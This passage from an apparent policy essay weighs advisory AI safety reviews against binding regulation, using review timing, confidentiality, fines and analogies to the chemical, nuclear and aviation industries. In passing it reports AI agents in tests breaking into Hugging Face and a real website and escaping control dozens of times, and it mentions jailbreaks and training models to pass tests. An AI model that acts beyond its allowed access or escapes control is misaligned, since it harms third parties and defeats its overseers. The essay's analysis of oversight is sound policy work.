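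A 30-day window is long enough for thousands of short requests, but tests of AI agents take longer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost on Zero Energy (15.4 hours and $168), 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and seven copies of the model running continuously could finish them in 30 days. For 3,000 runs, the tester would need about 65 copies and $500,000. Finding enough people to read the transcripts could be harder. If each transcript takes an hour, reading 3,000 would take 19 people a 160-hour working month.

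The review window also has to leave time for repairs. If testers find a flaw on day 20 of a 30-day review and the developer installs a new filter on day 25, the clean trials with the old filter no longer count towards the bound, and the testers have five days to start again. UK AISI describes starting with quick automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Worrying results lead to another one to two weeks of closer testing, and then to deeper work that can take several weeks. A 30-day review could therefore end when the deeper work has only just begun.

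UK AISI saves time by designing and approving its tests before it receives the model. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, although nobody has settled how similar the earlier model must be. With such preparation, 30 days could be enough to find serious flaws and put a useful bound on how often a particular filter fails, but it is too short to show that an agent's dangerous behaviour is extremely rare.

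### Candour and publicity

A company has less reason to hide a weakness from a reviewer who cannot publish it. Homewood and colleagues expect confidential reviews to be more open because managers and employees will worry less about their reputations. They cite the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which keeps its review findings confidential, though a plant may announce that a review took place. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior management. If they expect their words to become public, they may keep quiet or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

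But outsiders then have to trust a reviewer whose work they cannot check. They can't tell whether a reassuring verdict reflects strong evidence or something the reviewer missed, and the company is under less pressure to fix the problems the reviewer found. METR helps by stating whether redacted material mattered to its conclusions, but readers must still trust that statement.

Homewood and colleagues' argument for confidentiality is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of how much more AI companies disclose in private. Their argument also justifies less secrecy than some companies have wanted. Under contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers needed the company's written approval before publishing, and both their own work and the terms of the agreement counted as confidential. OpenAI can protect itself from competitors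 by keeping an unreleased model's design secret, but hiding the rules of the review mostly prevents readers from judging how independent it was.

A sensible compromise would be to keep sensitive facts private and publish the reviewer's verdict, methods, access and level of confidence. A second reviewer with the same clearance could then examine the full evidence and publish whether they agree. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would no longer depend on a single organisation. Because the company would have to show its secrets to more people, a second review would make most sense for the most important conclusions, such as a finding that a model's catastrophic risk is low.

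### Terms for redaction, security, disagreement and withdrawal

A contract could let the company redact trade secrets, security details and information that would help an attacker, as long as it gives a reason for each removal. The company should not be able to redact the reviewer's conclusion or their description of the access they had. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove. The company should also have a deadline for reading the draft, so that it can't block publication by taking too long.

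Security terms have to protect both the developer's secrets and the reviewer's tests. Developers can offer something close to white-box access through an interface that runs the reviewer's analysis without letting anyone copy the weights. For more sensitive work, reviewers can come to the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. In return, UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, since a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model to pass them. Technology that protects both sides is still immature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and AISI that used only small systems not in commercial use.

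The contract also needs to prevent a test from harming anyone else. AISI's incident in July 2026 involved 19 unsanctioned events, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of them involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them exactly how they could use it. In another case, Irregular believed it had cut its test off from the internet, but a faulty setup let a model attack a real website with the same name as the fictional target. After these incidents, OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside testing, including isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report an incident. It makes sense to agree on all this before anyone lowers a model's safeguards.

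When the company and the reviewer disagree, the company should be able to correct factual errors and publish a reply, but the reviewer should make the final judgment. OpenAI did something similar when outside experts reviewed its safety tests for gpt-oss, an open model. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid independent mediation for disputes that delay the review, such as whether a reviewer may see a particular log.

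A developer needs the right to suspend access after a leak or a dangerous test, but it should have to give written reasons and let an independent person review them. The reviewer should be free to announce that access has ended and to publish what it has already found, after the usual redactions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already can. To keep companies from withdrawing silently, the reviewer could publish the list of participants on the first day, before there are any findings.

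## How advisory review compares with binding regulation

Good contract terms help a reviewer only if the developer agrees to them. A law can bind an unwilling developer, but it may achieve less than advisory review if the officials who apply it are slow, understaffed or badly informed. The comparison also depends on what the review is meant to achieve.

### What counts as effective

A review might get developers to take part, reveal information, improve safeguards, change a threshold, delay a release or reduce harm. These outcomes don't always occur together, since a company can cooperate fully with a reviewer and change nothing afterwards. The table gives public AI examples of each outcome.

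| Outcome | Advisory review | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Leading developers work with CAISI, AISI and METR, though Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 | More than 30 companies answered the EU's formal requests |
| Disclosure | Anthropic corrected an answer after METR asked for details | OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, according to his complaint |
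| Changed safeguards | OpenAI fixed jailbreaks that outside testers had found | Anthropic trained a new classifier while a US order kept its models offline |
| Changed thresholds | No clear public case | No clear public case |
| Delayed releases | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the White House's request | Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, though only after its release |
| Reduced harm | Unknown | Unknown |

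The GPT-5.6 delay may not count as a success for advisory review, because the government had used export law against Anthropic two weeks earlier. Delays may also be more common than the public record shows. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI does not list the cases, so it is hard to tell how many were requests and how many were orders.

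The row on thresholds may be incomplete too, because a company could move a threshold on a reviewer's advice without announcing why.

Reduced harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and good reviews halve it. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% without the reviews and 95% with them, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether the reviews worked. Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but the count may rise because companies have begun to look harder for them.

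Tests can also cause harm. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face from an evaluation in which the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, and Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal. A fair measure of harm would count such incidents against the reviews that cause them.

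### What a fine does to a developer's choice

Apart from the EU's limit on fines, the following figures are invented. A company has finished a model but not its safeguards. Releasing the model now, instead of waiting for the safeguards, is worth €200 million. The company's yearly turnover is €20 billion, so the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3% of that, or €600 million. If p is the chance that the regulator catches the company and fines it in full, a company that cares only about money will wait if:

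p × €600 million > €200 million, which gives p > 1/3

A one-in-three chance of a fine is a lot to expect from a regulator that had announced no fines against developers of general-purpose models by early December 2026. The chance needed to deter the company would probably be even higher. If the company expects to pay the fine three years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year, €600 million is worth about €450 million today, and p must exceed 44%. If the regulator would impose only €120 million, the company gains by releasing early even if it is certain to pay.

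Advisory review carries no fine, so only the risk to a company's reputation, contracts and insurance can deter it. If a critical review would cost the company €500 million in lost business, the chance of that loss must exceed 40% to deter it. A company that sells mainly to banks and governments might face a risk that high, but one whose customers never read safety reviews would not. Reputation and fines can also work together. A 20% chance of losing €500 million in business is an expected loss of €100 million, and a one-in-six chance of the full fine would provide the rest of the deterrent.

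The next table shows how some American penalties compare, treating a dollar as worth a euro and assuming the company is certain to pay. The FRONTIER Act figure comes from *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

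| Rule | Maximum penalty | What would cancel out a gain of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 600 million for this company | A third of the maximum fine |
| California's SB 53 | 1 million per violation | 200 violations |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (a bill) | 1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 200 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | 2 million a day, or 20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 100 days, or 10 days of defiance |

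A regulator that can block a release can take away the €200 million itself, because a company that is refused approval gains nothing from having been ready early. But if a refusal only delays the company, it may as well submit the model with weak safeguards and hope the regulator doesn't notice. A regulator that spots the problem one time in three would then stop a third of the unsafe releases without making the company any more careful. Requiring approval therefore works better alongside penalties for misleading the regulator.

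Recalling a model after release is less effective. If the €200 million is earned evenly over 180 days and the regulator acts after 30, the company keeps about €33 million. Combined with a €600 million fine, the recall lowers the chance of getting caught needed to deter the company from 33% to 26%. The public is still exposed to the model for a month, and if the company published the model's weights, a recall will not retrieve the copies.

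### A voluntary programme without sanctions

The chemical industry has tried letting companies set their own safety targets without punishing those that fall short. Its American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no numerical target. Companies graded their own progress every year, and the association had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes. Under AI safety frameworks, companies also write their own targets and mostly judge for themselves whether they have met them.

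King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

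Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this estimate relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' improvement, but weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

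Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to belong, so membership was a poor sign that a company was clean. These companies may have joined for protection against criticism, or they may have reported their emissions more carefully.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who had looked only at the members would probably have credited the programme with the fall. AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. For example, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold, but there is no comparison group of developers that AISI did not advise.

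A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed plants until 2001 and tried to correct for which companies chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But a companion paper by the same two economists estimated that the programme cut accidents by more than half. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If AI companies respond in the same way, voluntary standards might do more to prevent model theft than to prevent misuse by customers.

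By 2002 the industry had also replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Published criticism can therefore change an industry's rules without legal force, though the industry had already used the weaker version here for about a decade.

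### Being watched and being threatened

Regulators can add close monitoring as well as fines. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when companies keep their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

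The finding about threats raises doubts about the American approach to AI, because Anthropic published its promises to the government under the threat of renewed export controls. If developers behave like these plants, officials should check such promises more closely than ones a company made freely. However, the evidence is not experimental. Regulators may mainly threaten companies they already distrust, which would make threats look less useful than they are.

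In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky concludes that being watched matters more than being threatened, and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". This is somewhat encouraging for reviewers without legal powers, but most AI reviewers see only what the developer shows them, whereas environmental inspectors can enter a plant without its owner's invitation. Short and Toffel themselves concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

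### A board that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes to regulators, companies and others, but cannot order them to act. The board has long reported that recipients take acceptable action on roughly 80% of its recommendations. This record shows that advice can work when the adviser is respected and the public has just seen what went wrong.

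The board's conclusions are advisory, but it has two advantages that AISI and METR lack. It can subpoena evidence for its investigations, and the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

The 80% figure also counts cheap and expensive changes equally. After a head-on train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began pressing for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver makes a mistake. Almost four decades later, most railways had still not followed this advice. Congress made the systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The railways finished installing them at the end of 2020, twelve years after the law passed and five years after its original deadline.

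A reviewer could report a similarly high acceptance rate if an AI developer adopted nine small improvements but rejected a tenth recommendation to delay the release. Reviewers should therefore publish whether the company accepted each recommendation and at least a rough estimate of what it would have cost the company.

### The case for advice

Advisory review is quick to arrange. AISI was testing unreleased models by February 2024, about two and a half years before the European Commission could fine a developer of general-purpose models. Congress has been slower still, with eleven bills from one AI package clearing a House committee in the summer of 2026 but none reaching the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Supporters of binding rules can fairly reply that although a law takes a long time to pass, officials can use it quickly afterwards.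 An emergency order under ARI's proposal would take effect immediately, while AISI may have to wait for an invitation and may never receive one.

Companies may also tell an adviser things they would hide from a prosecutor. A law can reduce this concealment by protecting honest reports. ARI would protect a developer that corrects its own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalise one solely for a truthful disclosure. Advisory review does not guarantee candour, especially if the reviewer can publish.

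The lack of mature tests is a better argument for advisory review. METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey and suggest better evidence for next time, but a statute requiring the survey would have needed an amendment. Good tests can also become outdated, as Zero Energy did within months, so a threshold based on one may soon need a harder test.

Legislators can address this by leaving the details to a regulator. ARI proposes regular updates to its standards but would not let the public's safety margin fall below its previous level. That limit would stop companies from lobbying for weaker protection. But if the regulator set an unnecessarily strict standard early on, correcting it would be hard, since relaxing it would require proof that people were no less safe.

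### The case for binding rules

Voluntary review misses any developer that declines, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that the companies with the worst records are the least likely to keep their promises. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress should require every AI company to accept independent monitors. But such a law would not let American inspectors enter a Chinese laboratory, and banning sales of the laboratory's model in the United States would not stop people from downloading the weights.

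Binding rules can also protect a careful company from its rivals. In the calculation above, part of the €200 million might come from beating a competitor to market. If both companies have to wait, releasing early might be worth only €60 million in earlier sales. To deter early release, the chance of a full fine would then need to exceed only 10%, instead of 33%. Advice can have this effect only if the competitor follows it too, which was essentially Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise in February 2026.

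The usual objection is that the same rules cost small companies proportionally more. A €10 million review is trivial for a company with €20 billion in turnover but could ruin a start-up. ARI would therefore cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations. These thresholds exempt small companies, but a developer that finds a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model could also escape the rules. ARI accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure and wants the regulator to replace it with one based on capabilities.

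A law is also harder to abandon than a company's framework or a voluntary accord. But a weak law can last just as long as a strong one and may take the place of something better.

### How binding rules fail

A binding law can narrowly limit the government's power to block AI models, as Anthropic's draft bill would. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking the model, and no other agency could suspend a model's development or use.

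Requiring officials to go before a judge would have given Anthropic the legal process it lacked in June. But in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. That seems right for a model whose danger is serious but uncertain, since officials would have to show that the risk was imminent before anyone could study the model properly.

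Laws can also fail to cover the event that prompted them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the bill covers neither the system nor the incident.

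A regulator with binding powers still needs enough staff to use them. In comments on an earlier blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and a proper review takes one team 30 days. Reviewing all 30 models a year would require at least three teams. With one team, the regulator would have to delay most releases, shorten each review to about 12 days, or approve models it had barely examined.

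Regulators can fail even with enough power if they rely on the company for information. The Federal Aviation Administration could have kept Boeing's 737 MAX on the ground, but it had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees and did not fully understand a new flight control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Gujarat's pollution regulator also lacked reliable information because it received false audits. The power to block AI releases would likewise be of little use to a regulator that did not know which ones to block.

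### Mixed designs

Advice and enforcement can support each other. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute reviews its members, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can back its reviews with enforcement. The institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. Both times the commission did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Plant operators therefore had good reason to take the institute's advice.

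The Trump administration was considering something similar for AI in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Lau and colleagues. The independent watchdog would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them.

Three proposals to regulate the most advanced models were before Congress by December 4. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with ARI's proposal.

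| Proposal | Who examines developers | Main powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release | Slow reviews would hold up safe models too |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, power to block a release, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
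| ARI's proposal | Government examiners, with private ones added later | Minimum standards for frameworks, and emergency orders | Needs many expert examiners from the start |

The proposals differ in how they would treat the developer whose only biological threshold is the ability to create a new pandemic virus. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier could criticise the threshold but would have no federal safety standard to measure it against. To block a model, the government would have to show that the particular model was dangerous enough. The original version, introduced in July, required an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

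The MONITOR Act would require the company to get approval before releasing the model. Whether this helped would depend on the test for approval, since the model would pass if officials checked only whether the company had followed its own framework.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the model itself would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test it before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have made the Hugging Face attack expensive for the developer even if no regulator had acted.

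ARI deals with thresholds most directly. It separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. Private examiners could eventually help answer the first question, but the government would always decide the second. Every framework would have to define its thresholds by model behaviour or test results and state the conditions for stopping development. If the company and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved it. This would give examiners far more influence than METR has, though a careless examiner could delay a safe model.

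ARI's plan for private examiners resembles the Gujarat reforms. The government would do all the examining at first. If enough qualified organisations appeared, each developer would get two examiners for every type of risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one and the government would assign the other. Fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between the two reports would trigger a closer look. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is necessary. It suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

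ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic early on a Friday evening, so under this rule he would have had until Monday evening to go to court. A judge would then have needed substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with eight other models, and the government could have explained why it disagreed. The order would have stayed in force for a limited period while the court decided. The government could therefore have acted almost as quickly as it did in June, but it would have found it much harder to continue the suspension without good evidence.

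The prospects for any of these designs are uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Only the SAFE AI Act had a formal Republican backer in early December. If Congress passed it in January, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would not apply until mid-2028. Until then, American reviewers would depend largely on what developers agreed to show them.
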